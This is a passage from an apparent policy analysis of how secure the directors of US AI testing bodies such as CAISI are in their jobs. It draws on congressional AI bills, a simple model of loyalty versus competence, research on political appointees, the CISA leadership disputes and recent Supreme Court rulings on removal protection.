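The NSA has an old and widely accepted purpose, a large budget, and staff with security clearances, so on the third view its head should be safer than CAISI's. But in April 2025 Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, without giving a public reason, even though nobody had proposed that the agency stop gathering intelligence. Laura Loomer, an activist close to the president, said she had urged him to dismiss Haugh for disloyalty, but the administration did not confirm that this was the reason.

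Mandatory reviews might put the institute's director under more pressure. An official who can hold up a product for two months, and then require changes to it, matters far more to AI companies than one who depends on their goodwill. The deadline would also tempt a government that wanted models released quickly to leave the review team short of staff and let the time run out.

### What the November elections changed

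None of the four proposals had become law when the elections took place. By mid-September the package containing H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that in late November House Republicans still wanted to pass their summer AI bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. The article gave the centre's funding as $100 million a year, which matches the Great American draft and not H.R. 9363, so it is unclear which text they meant to pass. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced.

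The elections weakened the bargain behind some of these bills, because Democrats were about to control both chambers and had less reason to accept a broad override of state laws in exchange for Republican votes. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cited on 1 December. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

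Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She co-sponsored S. 3952, with its voluntary guidelines, but has also called for enforceable standards developed by NIST and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. As chair, she might treat a voluntary centre as a first step towards them. Republicans who accepted the centre because it could not regulate anyone would then have a reason to oppose it.

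The parties continued to cooperate elsewhere. Two Democrats and a Republican now lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of broader AI safety legislation in November. Democrats still need Republican votes, because their Senate majority falls short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and they lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

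### When Congress agrees and the president chooses

The most serious objection to the third view is that the people who agree about CAISI are mostly in Congress, while the people who choose its director work for the president. A Commerce Secretary can replace the director even after a unanimous committee vote.

In the week that Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026, a White House official and leading members of both parties all supported a stronger centre. The committee had voted for H.R. 9363 in late June. On 22 July, two days after Fall resigned, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have backed Obernolte's amendment for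 $100 million.

Someone who holds the third view can reply that this agreement was too general to count as agreement on the mandate. People inside the administration may have agreed that somebody should test AI models without agreeing on whether CAISI should do it or who should be told the results. Kratsios wanted more money for testing, but other officials had stopped the centre from publishing its results. According to a Bloomberg report cited in the July roundup, the White House was also considering a separate body to vet models, based on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. By autumn the companies were hiring outside evaluators with the government's encouragement, and Logan Koepke, of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role that left for government testing.

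This reply saves the theory but makes it less useful. A director can hardly rely on the president, the Commerce Secretary and several White House offices all agreeing on both the general purpose and the details. Such agreement also would not have helped Burns if the Washington Post's sources were right about why he left.

Congress can still make the executive's freedom harder to use. The law firm Jones Walker writes in *AI After The Midterms* (2026) that Congress can "investigate, fund, delay, and decline". WilmerHale, another law firm, expects the new majorities to ask how CAISI's changes of leader have affected its capacity and independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). A Secretary who has to explain a dismissal at a public hearing may reconsider it, as Weeks did after the protests of 1953.

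A statute listing the centre's duties would help in a similar way, because a new director would inherit those duties and the administration would gain less from changing directors. Congress could also require the Secretary to report the reasons for a director's departure within, say, 30 days. This would let voters and legislators judge the decision without limiting the president's choice. None of the four director clauses includes such a requirement.

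## Does disagreement over an agency's mandate bring tighter control of its leaders?

A government that can dismiss an agency's head at will still has reasons to keep her. Dismissing her takes time and attracts attention, and her successor may be worse at the job. Replacing her is therefore worthwhile only if the government wants something quite different from what she is doing. A small model, using illustrative numbers rather than data from a real agency, shows how large that difference must be.

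### Loyalty against competence

Imagine a line on which 0 is the policy the government wants. The agency's head aims at a point some distance *d* away, and her mistakes push the result above or below that point. If the government's loss is the square of the gap between the result and 0, its expected loss is

d² + v

where *v* is the variance of her errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Suppose a head aims at 1 and her errors are equally likely to be +1 or −1, which gives a variance of 1. The result is then either 2 or 0, the loss is 4 or 0, and the average loss is 2, which is 1² + 1.

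Suppose a new government inherits an expert whose errors have a variance of 1. It could replace her with a loyalist who wants exactly what it wants but whose errors have a variance of 4. The government's expected loss is *d*² + 1 with the expert and 4 with the loyalist, so it keeps the expert if *d* is below the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

Replacing her can also harm the government, such as through bad press or the resignation of staff who admired her. In this example, that harm is 5, and the other losses are multiplied by the stakes, meaning how much the agency's work matters to the government. At a distance of 2, the government loses 5 per unit of stakes with the expert and 4 with the loyalist. It gains 1 per unit by replacing her, so it does so only when the stakes exceed 5.

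| Expert's distance from the government | Loss with the expert | Loss with the loyalist | When replacement pays, if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Never |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 4 | Never |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Stakes above 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | Stakes above about 0.8 |

In this model, disagreement puts the agency's head at risk of removal only when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose two parties alternate in power, and each appoints a head who shares its aims. If the parties' positions are −0.8 and 0.8, a new government inherits a head at a distance of 1.6 and keeps her. If the parties move apart to −1 and 1, the distance is 2, and every change of government puts the head's job at risk.

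Higher stakes make an expert's job more secure if her aims are close enough to the government's. At a distance of 1, she leaves the government 2 better off per unit of stakes. If ministers start to care more about AI testing, a director whose aims are close to theirs should therefore become more secure, and one whose aims are far from theirs should become less so.

An agency head is also safer when few others have her expertise. If the best loyalist available had a variance of 10, the government would keep the expert until her distance reached 3. The directors of AI institutes may have this protection, since few people know how to test the newest models.

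The model assumes that the government knows what the head wants, but governments often have to guess from signs such as her party or last employer, as the White House reportedly did with Collin Burns. The model also leaves out her willingness to follow orders. A British civil servant has a duty to support the government in office, so in her case *d* should include only the disagreement that remains after ministers have told her what to do.

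### Whether a new head changes an agency's work

Replacing an agency's head makes sense only if a new one would change what the agency does. In a 1991 article, "The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy", the political scientists Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the output of seven American agencies during the late Carter and early Reagan years. The agencies included the Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Wood and Waterman looked for shifts in each agency's output after political events, such as a new head, a budget cut, a congressional hearing or a reorganisation.

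All seven agencies responded to politicians in some way. In five of them, output shifted soon after the leadership changed. Wood and Waterman concluded that appointments were the most important means of control, ahead of budgets, legislation and reorganisation.

The timing is good evidence that new heads made a difference. But Reagan's arrival changed many things at once, and some staff may have changed their behaviour in response to the election result. The study shows why a president who disagrees with an agency would want to choose its head. But because it begins after the decision to appoint someone, it doesn't show how much disagreement leads him to replace one.

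A new head does not always prevail, either. In a 1988 article, Wood studied the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of clean air rules and found that an agency with enough resources and zeal could move its output in the direction opposite to what elected politicians wanted. A president who expects such resistance might conclude that he needs to replace other staff as well as the head.

### Where presidents put loyalists

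David Lewis addressed the link with disagreement more directly in his 2008 book *The Politics of Presidential Appointments*, which compared the number of political appointees across agencies and over time. In his theory, as in the model above, an appointee can bring an agency closer to the president's policy but may do the work less well. Lewis found that presidents tended to add appointees in agencies whose policy leanings differed from theirs, especially after the White House changed parties.

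Lewis and Joshua Clinton asked experts on American government to rate 82 agencies from liberal to conservative, and combined their answers with facts about the agencies. Because this measure doesn't directly use how presidents treat an agency, it avoids counting a dismissal as proof of the disagreement that supposedly caused it. The experts may still have remembered which agencies past presidents had fought with, and a single rating per agency can't reflect a recent dispute. An agency can also lean left without anyone disputing its mandate, so the ratings measure something broader than disagreement over mandates.

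Jobs that presidents give as rewards follow a different pattern. In the 2014 article "Presidents and Patronage", Gary Hollibaugh, Gabriel Horton and Lewis examined 1,307 people whom the Obama administration appointed in its first six months. Appointees who seemed to have got their jobs as rewards tended to go to agencies that shared the president's views or were not central to his agenda, or where they could do little damage to performance.

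Agreement on an agency's mandate may not lead to appointments on merit. A president may send loyalists to control an agency he distrusts, but he may also use an agency he is content with to find jobs for his campaign staff. An AI institute that everyone supported but nobody thought urgent could end up with former campaign staff as its leaders. Leaders appointed during a dispute over the mandate might even be more capable, because a president with a policy to carry out needs people who can do it.

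### Who leaves after a change of government

Evidence on departures bears more directly on what happens to sitting heads. Dan Wood and Miner Marchbanks took up the question of tenure in a 2008 article, "What Determines How Long Political Appointees Serve?" Arrival and departure dates alone can't show why appointees left. If ten heads leave in the first year of a new presidency, the president may have dismissed them all, or they may have resigned because they didn't want to work for him. Disagreement is the cause in both cases, but only dismissal is an act of political control. Or they may have been leaving that year anyway, because American appointees expect to go when the president who appointed them does.

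Comparing agencies after the same election removes some of this doubt. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and Lewis used federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 to study how elections affect departures. Departures of senior career employees rose after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose leanings differed from the new president's. They had no duty to leave with the old president, and every agency went through the same election, so neither a custom of resigning nor the timing of the election explains the difference between agencies. The records don't show how many chose to leave and how many were pushed out by their new superiors.

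Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to measure the politics of individual officials. They found large partisan swings among political appointees when the presidency changed parties, but none in the civil service as a whole. Their result may conflict less with the other study than it seems, because senior career staff are a small part of the civil service and have the most reason to care who is president.

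Neither study is mainly about agency heads. "The Political Dynamics of Bureaucratic Turnover", by Carl Dahlström and Mikael Holmgren, traces the careers of everyone who ran a Swedish government agency between 1960 and 2014. Swedish heads serve fixed terms, and the constitution keeps ministers out of many of their decisions, so a new government has less reason and less power to replace them than an American president does. Even so, heads were considerably more likely to leave after power passed from one side of politics to the other.

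Sweden is a useful test for AI institutes because ministers there choose agency heads without a legislative vote, as the Commerce Secretary does at CAISI. The obvious explanation for heads leaving after a change of government is that they and the new government disagree. Dahlström and Holmgren note that the new government may look for people who share its aims, and that heads who dislike its policies may look for other jobs.

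The Swedish study measures disagreement by changes of the governing party, which are easy to date but a crude measure, because a new government may disagree with its predecessor about schools and agree about the weather service. There were also few changes to study. The Social Democrats governed without a break until 1976, and power then passed between left and right only about half a dozen times by the end of 2014. The study covers hundreds of agency heads, but many of them experienced the same changes of government, so they provide far fewer separate tests. If the government that took office in 1991, for example, also reorganised many agencies for economic reasons, a statistical study could easily count the resulting departures as partisan.

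### Polarised parties and empty posts

Disagreement between parties can also change how appointment rules work. Many American commissions must include members of both parties. Presidents used to fill some of the other party's seats with nominal members who agreed with the president. Neal Devins and Lewis argued in "Not-So Independent Agencies" (2008) that this became harder as the parties moved apart. Senators now expect those seats to go to reliable members of the other party. A new president may therefore face a hostile majority on a commission at first, then gain a loyal one once enough terms have expired.

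The argument is plausible, but it relies on comparing one era of American politics with another. Over the same decades, presidents' staffs grew and presidents learned to vet candidates more carefully, so it is hard to say how much of the change polarisation caused.

A president may also prefer to appoint nobody. In her 2021 article "Control without Confirmation", Christina Kinane argued that a president who wants an agency to do less can leave its senior posts empty, while one who wants it to do more is better off with acting officials, who can start carrying out the president's plans before the Senate confirms anyone. She found patterns consistent with this in vacancies across the fifteen cabinet departments, from Carter's presidency to Obama's.

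The model above can also cover an empty post. Suppose that without a head the agency ends up, on average, 0.5 from what the government wants, with a variance of 3. The government's expected loss is then 3.25, less than the 4 it would lose with the loyalist. A government that wanted little from the agency might accept this for years, particularly since leaving the post empty requires no hearing.

Kinane's explanation is hard to distinguish from neglect, because a president who wants an agency to shrink and one who has forgotten about it will both leave its posts empty. Delay before a nomination is fair evidence of the president's priorities, but delay afterward may be evidence only about the Senate. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has had both kinds of delay, as well as a dismissal that the president himself explained publicly.

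### Why Trump dismissed Chris Krebs

Congress created CISA in 2018, during Trump's first term, with little opposition. The agency helps protect critical infrastructure, including power plants, banks and voting systems. Trump chose Chris Krebs as its first director, and Krebs spent much of 2020 helping states secure the presidential election. CISA also ran a web page that corrected false rumours about voting.

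After Trump lost, Krebs drew attention to a statement by election officials that called the election the "most secure in American history", according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead an agency protecting US elections*. Trump dismissed him on 17 November 2020, announcing on Twitter that he did so because he considered the statement about the election's security highly inaccurate. The evidence that a disagreement led to this dismissal therefore comes from Trump himself rather than from unnamed officials.

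However, Trump and Krebs at first disagreed about a finding, not about what CISA was for. Trump had appointed Krebs, and protecting elections was part of the job. If Krebs had reported that hackers had altered the count, Trump would hardly have complained that CISA was exceeding its mandate. In terms of the model, the distance between the two men grew suddenly because Trump's interests changed on a subject where he had a great deal at stake.

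The model explains the timing poorly, though. Trump had about nine weeks left in office, so a more loyal director could have done very little for him. He may have wanted to punish Krebs, or to warn other officials against contradicting him. The model includes neither motive, and both are reasons to dismiss someone even without a better replacement.

### Two versions of CISA's job

The dispute over CISA's mandate grew in the following years. In 2020, CISA had forwarded state officials' reports of false claims about voting to social media companies. Republicans said this amounted to censorship and had singled out conservatives. CISA officials replied that they had only helped states notify the companies and never told the companies what to do, according to AP's *Senate committee advances Trump nominee to lead cybersecurity agency* (2025).

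In 2023 a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2024 without deciding whether CISA had censored anyone, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government's actions had harmed them.

When Trump returned to office, CISA's critics were in charge. Kristi Noem told senators in January 2025 that the agency had strayed "far off mission". She then became Homeland Security Secretary, with authority over CISA. In April Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs, more than four years after dismissing him.

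The administration changed CISA mainly by shrinking it. About 1,000 people left, roughly a third of the workforce. Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, connect these losses to the years of Republican complaints and to the agency's low profile before the November 2026 elections. The administration's 2027 budget would cut another $385 million and about 867 posts. According to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*, the administration argued that restructuring would return the agency to its core responsibilities, such as defending federal networks.

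The proposed cuts that would affect election security fit this explanation, but those to critical infrastructure protection fit it less well, because the administration counted that work as a core responsibility. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, complained that the budget would cut programmes that warn water systems and other utilities about threats. The administration had also reduced staff in many agencies that had nothing to do with disinformation, so CISA would probably have lost people even if it had never contacted a social media company.

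Few people disputed most of CISA's work, and election officials from both parties praised its help. As with the battery additive at the National Bureau of Standards, a small part of the agency's work caused most of the trouble. But CISA's opponents kept power long enough to act on their complaint.

### Four holds on Sean Plankey

Trump nominated Sean Plankey to run CISA in March 2025. Plankey had worked on cyber policy in Trump's first administration, and cybersecurity experts and industry leaders praised the choice, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He agreed with the administration on the disputed part of CISA's mandate. At his July hearing, he promised to "restore CISA to its congressional authorities" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Nominee Pushes Cyber Law Renewal, Ducks Election Questions*, 2025). He also pledged to Republican Senator Josh Hawley that he would keep the agency out of what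 Hawley called censorship, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley Secures Pledge from Trump Nominee to Ditch the Biden-era Government Censorship*, 2025).

Democrats were less happy. Richard Blumenthal asked Plankey whether the 2020 election had been rigged, and what he would do if Trump pressed him to say that a future one was. Plankey replied that he had not reviewed the security of all fifty states' systems. The committee advanced his nomination by 9 votes to 6. A month earlier it had voted 11 to 1 for Sean Cairncross as national cyber director, CyberScoop reported, so Democrats evidently did not oppose every cybersecurity nominee. The difference may reflect the dispute over CISA's role in elections, though Democrats may also have liked Plankey's answers less.

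Republicans controlled the Senate, so this opposition should not have been enough to stop him, but a series of holds did. A hold is a senator's notice that he objects to a nomination. It forces the Senate's leaders either to satisfy him or to use scarce floor time on the nomination. The table is based on MeriTalk's *White House Withdraws CISA Director Nomination of Sean Plankey* (2026).

| Senator | Reason for the hold | Connection with CISA's mandate |
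|---|---|---|
| Ron Wyden, Democrat | CISA would not release a 2022 report on telecommunications security | About what CISA publishes |
| Rick Scott, Republican | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ended a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard | None |
| Ted Budd, Republican | Cuts to disaster relief for North Carolina | None |
| Thom Tillis, Republican | Noem had not appeared before the Judiciary Committee | None |

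Three of the four reasons had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Tillis's hold covered every DHS nominee, and he imposed it after the committee's chairman had twice asked Noem to testify and got no commitment, Miller (2026) reported for Fox News. These senators used Plankey as leverage because he was waiting for a vote and his department wanted him. Senators were using nominees this way before the quarrel over disinformation. In 2021 Scott delayed the confirmation of Jen Easterly, Biden's choice for the same job, in a dispute over whether Biden would visit the Mexican border.

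Sen. Ron Wyden's hold is harder to classify. His office blamed a large Chinese intrusion into American phone networks on companies' poor security and on federal agencies that had failed to hold them accountable. He wanted CISA to release the report it had kept private so that Congress and the public could understand the danger. Whether CISA should expose companies' weaknesses is close to a question about its mandate, but Wyden did not ask for a different director.

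Scott's hold seems to have hurt Plankey's nomination the most. In December 2025 Senate Republicans left Plankey out of a group of nominees they were about to confirm together, and CyberScoop's *Sean Plankey nomination to lead CISA appears to be over* gave the Coast Guard contract as the apparent main reason. Trump nominated him again in January. CBS reported that someone had filed the paperwork by accident, which the White House denied, according to CyberScoop. Plankey had been advising the Coast Guard while he waited, and he left that post to address Scott's objection, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s CISA nominee said he left Coast Guard to address GOP hold* (2026). He still had not been confirmed in April, when he asked the president to withdraw his name, writing that the department needed a confirmed director "without further delay".

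The administration could have met most of these demands by publishing the report, restoring the contract and sending Noem to the committee. It could also have asked Senate leaders to give Plankey's nomination floor time. It did not do enough of this to get him confirmed in thirteen months, which suggests that filling the post was not a high priority, but does not show that the administration wanted it empty. Governments have good reason to refuse such demands, since every concession encourages other senators to block someone else.

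Disagreement between the parties about CISA mostly does not explain the vacancy while Plankey was before the Senate. A researcher who recorded only whether a post was vacant and whether the parties disagreed about the agency would miss this and count CISA as a clear case of disagreement causing a vacancy. The later period, from late April to 9 November 2026, is better evidence for the theory, because Trump had no nominee for the Senate to block.

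### Michael LoSapio's nomination

Nick Andersen ran CISA as acting director during those months. He had taken over in February, when the previous acting head, Madhu Gottumukkala, moved to another job at DHS, according to MeriTalk. Andersen was well liked, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, praised his leadership.

According to CyberScoop, he was still approaching the 210-day limit in November, but Matishak and Smalley reported that his term had expired on 24 September and that he stayed on through "a bureaucratic move". The reporters may have counted from different dates, because the 210 days start again when a president withdraws a nomination. The limit falls on 24 September if counted from late February, and on 23 November if counted from Plankey's withdrawal on 27 April.

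On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data and software company that does a lot of government work. A former cybersecurity official noted that the nomination came just when Andersen needed one to remain acting director, and doubted that the administration would really push to confirm LoSapio. If the official was right, the nomination was partly a way to keep Andersen in place. But the official also said that LoSapio's name had come up months earlier, and LoSapio was qualified enough to be a serious choice. A cybersecurity executive who had worked with him called him an "exceptional choice", according to CyberScoop's *CISA director pick already drawing concern from Hill Dems over Palantir connection*.

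Democrats' first objection was to his employer, Palantir. Maggie Hassan, who was in line to chair the Senate committee responsible for the nomination, said that the company had provided tools for immigration enforcement and that she had "serious questions" about his independence. The reported objection to Burns was similar, with the parties reversed.

The hearing on 19 November lasted less than an hour. LoSapio would not say who had won the popular vote in 2020, and said he did not believe the riot at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 had been an attack. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* reported that Blumenthal told him he had "disqualified" himself by showing he was not independent of the White House. Senators spent little time on how LoSapio would run the agency. When Slotkin asked whether he would recommend a larger or smaller budget, he said he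 would have to assess the agency's needs first.

Wyden and Tillis both planned to place holds on him that day (DiMolfetta, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, 2026). Wyden said the country could not have "an insurrectionist Palantir executive" in charge of cybersecurity and election security. He was probably also still unhappy about the telecommunications report, since CISA had not released it by late October. Tillis gave no explicit reason at the time (Hilden, *GOP senator's defection imperils Trump's last-minute nomination spree*). Tillis later said he would not support any nominee who defended the riot or claimed that the 2020 election was stolen (Jewish Insider, *Sen. Thom Tillis blocks advancement of Sarah Rogers to lead USAGM*, 2026).

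These holds had much more to do with the job than a shipyard contract did. CISA helps to protect elections, and a director who won't say who won the last disputed one may not contradict a president who lies about the next. Wyden and Tillis doubted that LoSapio would carry out CISA's existing mandate, as Krebs had, if doing so embarrassed Trump. They were not asking for a different mandate. The model does not include the Senate, which matters here because a nominee whose views exactly match the president's may be his best choice and, for the same reason, unacceptable to senators whose votes he needs.

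LoSapio's nomination was apparently still unresolved in early December. Senate Republicans were trying to confirm more than 100 nominees in one package before the session ended, but a single senator could keep a nominee out of it. The Senate could still confirm a nominee left out of the package if its leaders found time for a separate vote. If it adjourned without confirming LoSapio, Trump would have to nominate him again in January, when Hassan was due to take over the committee and Democrats would have the votes to reject him.

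## Do fixed terms and removal protection keep leaders in office?

Trump could dismiss Chris Krebs by tweet because the director of CISA had neither a fixed term nor removal protection. People who want such rules for an AI institute often treat three claims as one: that a protected head stays longer, that governments choose different people when they cannot dismiss them, and that the agency works differently. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a president might not mind being unable to remove a director for six years if he chose her for her loyalty.

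In the United States, a leader's removal protection also depends on whether Congress may grant it, a question the Supreme Court answered most of on 29 June 2026.

### From a postmaster to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Constitution sets out how officials are appointed, but the only procedure it gives for removing them is impeachment. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which the law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement, holding that the president's executive power includes the power to remove executive officers.

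Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created a large exception. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed commissioner William Humphrey without giving any such reason. The Court ruled against Roosevelt because it saw the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive. Congress later gave members of dozens of other commissions and boards similar protection from removal.

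Congress also gave a few agencies a single director protected from removal, but the Court struck down that protection in two cases. In *Seila Law* (2020), it ruled 5 to 4 that the president must be able to dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court rejected the argument that this agency was different because it was smaller and weaker than the consumer bureau, holding that the rule did not depend on an agency's importance. President Biden dismissed the agency's director, a Trump appointee, on the day of the ruling.

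After *Collins*, the rule would apply to an AI institute whose own director is protected from removal, even if the institute were a small office with a budget of $10 million a year.

### Two rulings on the same day

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in federal court. He called all of this executive power, and held that officials who use such power must be removable at will. He argued that the people must know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials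 use it badly.

That is close to what Elena Kagan argued in 2001, but as a justice she joined the dissent. The two positions are consistent, because she had accepted in 2001 that Congress could protect agencies. The dissenters pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that independent commissions date from 1887.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided by 5 votes to 4, the Court let a different set of protections stand. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The allegations came from Bill Pulte, who then ran the housing agency from the *Collins* case. The majority upheld the law that lets a president dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).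 The majority also held that the president must first tell the governor the charges and let her answer them, and that courts may keep her in office while she sues. The justices did not decide whether Trump had good enough cause to remove Cook.

The majority treated the Federal Reserve as special because it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that presidents did not fully control. It would be hard to find a similar precedent for an AI institute. The closest candidate is the setting of weights and measures, which became NIST's work. But in the early republic, Thomas Jefferson and John Quincy Adams studied the subject as secretaries of state, whom presidents could dismiss at will.

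### What Congress can still offer a director

Congress could try to protect the head of CAISI from removal without making the centre a separate agency. The Commerce Secretary appoints the director and supervises her through other officials, so she is probably an "inferior officer", if she counts as an officer at all. The Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on removing inferior officers, for a naval cadet engineer in 1886 and an independent prosecutor in 1988. *Slaughter* did not overrule those cases, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the decision's reasoning raises doubts about them.

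Even before *Slaughter*, the Court had described this exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The head of CAISI has administrative authority because she runs an office. Under H.R. 9363 she would also help define which AI systems the office covers, which seems like policymaking.

A more promising argument is that CAISI does not exercise executive power. In *Slaughter* the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and CAISI cannot order a company to do anything. Roberts also noted that some offices Congress creates have no executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase that fairly describes testing models and publishing the results.

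But the older case he was citing treated such powers as a way to help Congress, whereas CAISI belongs to an executive department that may use its findings to restrict exports. The argument would work better for a testing body that reported to Congress. The Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and no statute lets the president dismiss him. An AI institute set up this way might lose influence over the departments that must act on its findings, and companies might fear that its reports would leak to individual members of Congress.

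| Protection | Example | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause, at a separate agency | Federal Housing Finance Agency, until 2021 | Unconstitutional |
| Dismissal only for cause, for a head whom a secretary appoints | Independent prosecutor in the 1988 case | Undecided, and doubtful for someone who runs an office |
| Fixed term, but removable at will | Commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Allowed |
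| Notice to Congress before removal | Director of the Census Bureau | Untested |
| Career post with civil service protection | Many senior executives | In force, though *Slaughter* raises questions |
| Head who works for Congress | Comptroller General | Undecided |

A fixed term without removal protection seems safe from legal challenge. The majority in *Slaughter* discussed James Madison's 1789 proposal that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President", and found nothing wrong with it.

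Making the director's job a career post would protect her more. Federal law reserves some senior posts for career executives where this is necessary for the public to trust the government's impartiality, and a testing office fits that criterion well. After her probation, a career executive can lose her job only for reasons such as misconduct or poor performance. Her superiors can still transfer her to another job, though a new agency head must wait 120 days before doing so against her will.

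Congress would find it much harder to protect a more powerful official from dismissal. The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would write rules and license auditors, so a clause protecting that officer would almost certainly fail. Congress can no longer give an AI official both real authority over companies and independence from the president.

A board would protect leaders less than it once did, because a president can now probably dismiss members of any board that exercises executive power. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a large majority before a board acts. Such a requirement makes it harder for a board to impose a rule, but it would do little to protect a testing body, because a president who wanted to suppress a report would be content if the board could not meet.

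Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, kept her post while the courts considered her dismissal. She received notice of her removal in May 2025, a day after her office published a report on how companies use copyrighted work to train AI models, though the timing does not prove that the report was the reason. The Librarian of Congress appoints the register, and Perlmutter argued that nobody with lawful authority over her post had dismissed her. The Supreme Court let her stay for the time being without ruling on her claim. A CAISI director could make a similar argument if a White House aide tried to dismiss her directly, but it would not protect her for long, because the president could tell the Commerce Secretary to dismiss her.

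### Career staff and Schedule Policy/Career

Staff below the director have generally been better protected from dismissal than the director. A career employee who has finished probation can usually appeal a dismissal to an independent board. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a plan from his first term, now called Schedule Policy/Career, to take that right away from career staff whose work influences policy.

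The Office of Personnel Management, which Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force runs, issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March. The office estimated that it would affect about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce. The president has to choose the posts in a separate order, so the rule did not move anyone by itself. Unions challenged it in court.

The rule forbids managers to dismiss people for their political views, but it also removes the outside appeal that would show whether a manager had done so. A CAISI scientist who only runs tests has a good case that she does not make policy, but the list might include the post of someone who writes the centre's guidance or chooses which dangers to test for.

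The schedule does not cover the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers, so it might not apply to a deputy director. This affects any plan to make a senior career official the automatic acting head, because an acting head whom the president can dismiss at will has little more protection than a political appointee.

### Whether protected heads stay longer

American cases are weak evidence of how much protection lengthens tenure, because there are few of them and the law keeps changing. The data on European regulators are better. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop collected the tenure dates of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in seventeen countries. They used two measures of political influence from research on central banks. One is the turnover rate of agency heads, and the other is the share of changes of government that are followed by a change of head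 within six months.

That share averaged only 9 per cent. Agencies with more formal independence scored higher on actual independence, a combined measure of the two, once Hanretty and Koop allowed for differences between countries. But the effect was modest, as an agency one standard deviation higher in formal independence scored only about 0.2 higher, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar difference in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and Britain, had around twice the effect.

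The result for formal independence is also a little fragile. It was weaker for changes of head within nine or twelve months of a new government than for changes within six months. The index of formal independence combines more than twenty rules, including some on budgets and staff, so it cannot show how much a ban on dismissal achieves alone.

Their examples suggest why the effect is small. Clear dismissals were rare, and most heads "jump before they are pushed". In the largest group of political departures, the government declined to renew a head's term, which removal protection does not prevent. Britain's Labour government did this to the head of the Office of Fair Trading, whom the Conservatives had appointed. Some observers told the *Financial Times* that he had refused to open politically inspired inquiries.

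Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* examined how long 300 heads of 100 regulators stayed in office, and whether they had ties to a governing or an opposition party. High formal independence protected heads with opposition ties from early removal, but such ties tended to shorten a head's time in office where independence was low.

This is good evidence for the claim about tenure, because it concerns the people a government has most reason to remove. But it does not show that the rules protect a head who has quarrelled with ministers over policy. The same article describes the case of Jorge Vasconcelos, who ran Portugal's energy regulator. The regulator had proposed allowing electricity network charges to rise by up to 16 per cent, but in December 2006 the government limited the increase to 6 per cent by decree. Vasconcelos resigned in protest, and within about two weeks the government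 replaced him with an economics professor who had been a junior minister in earlier Socialist cabinets.

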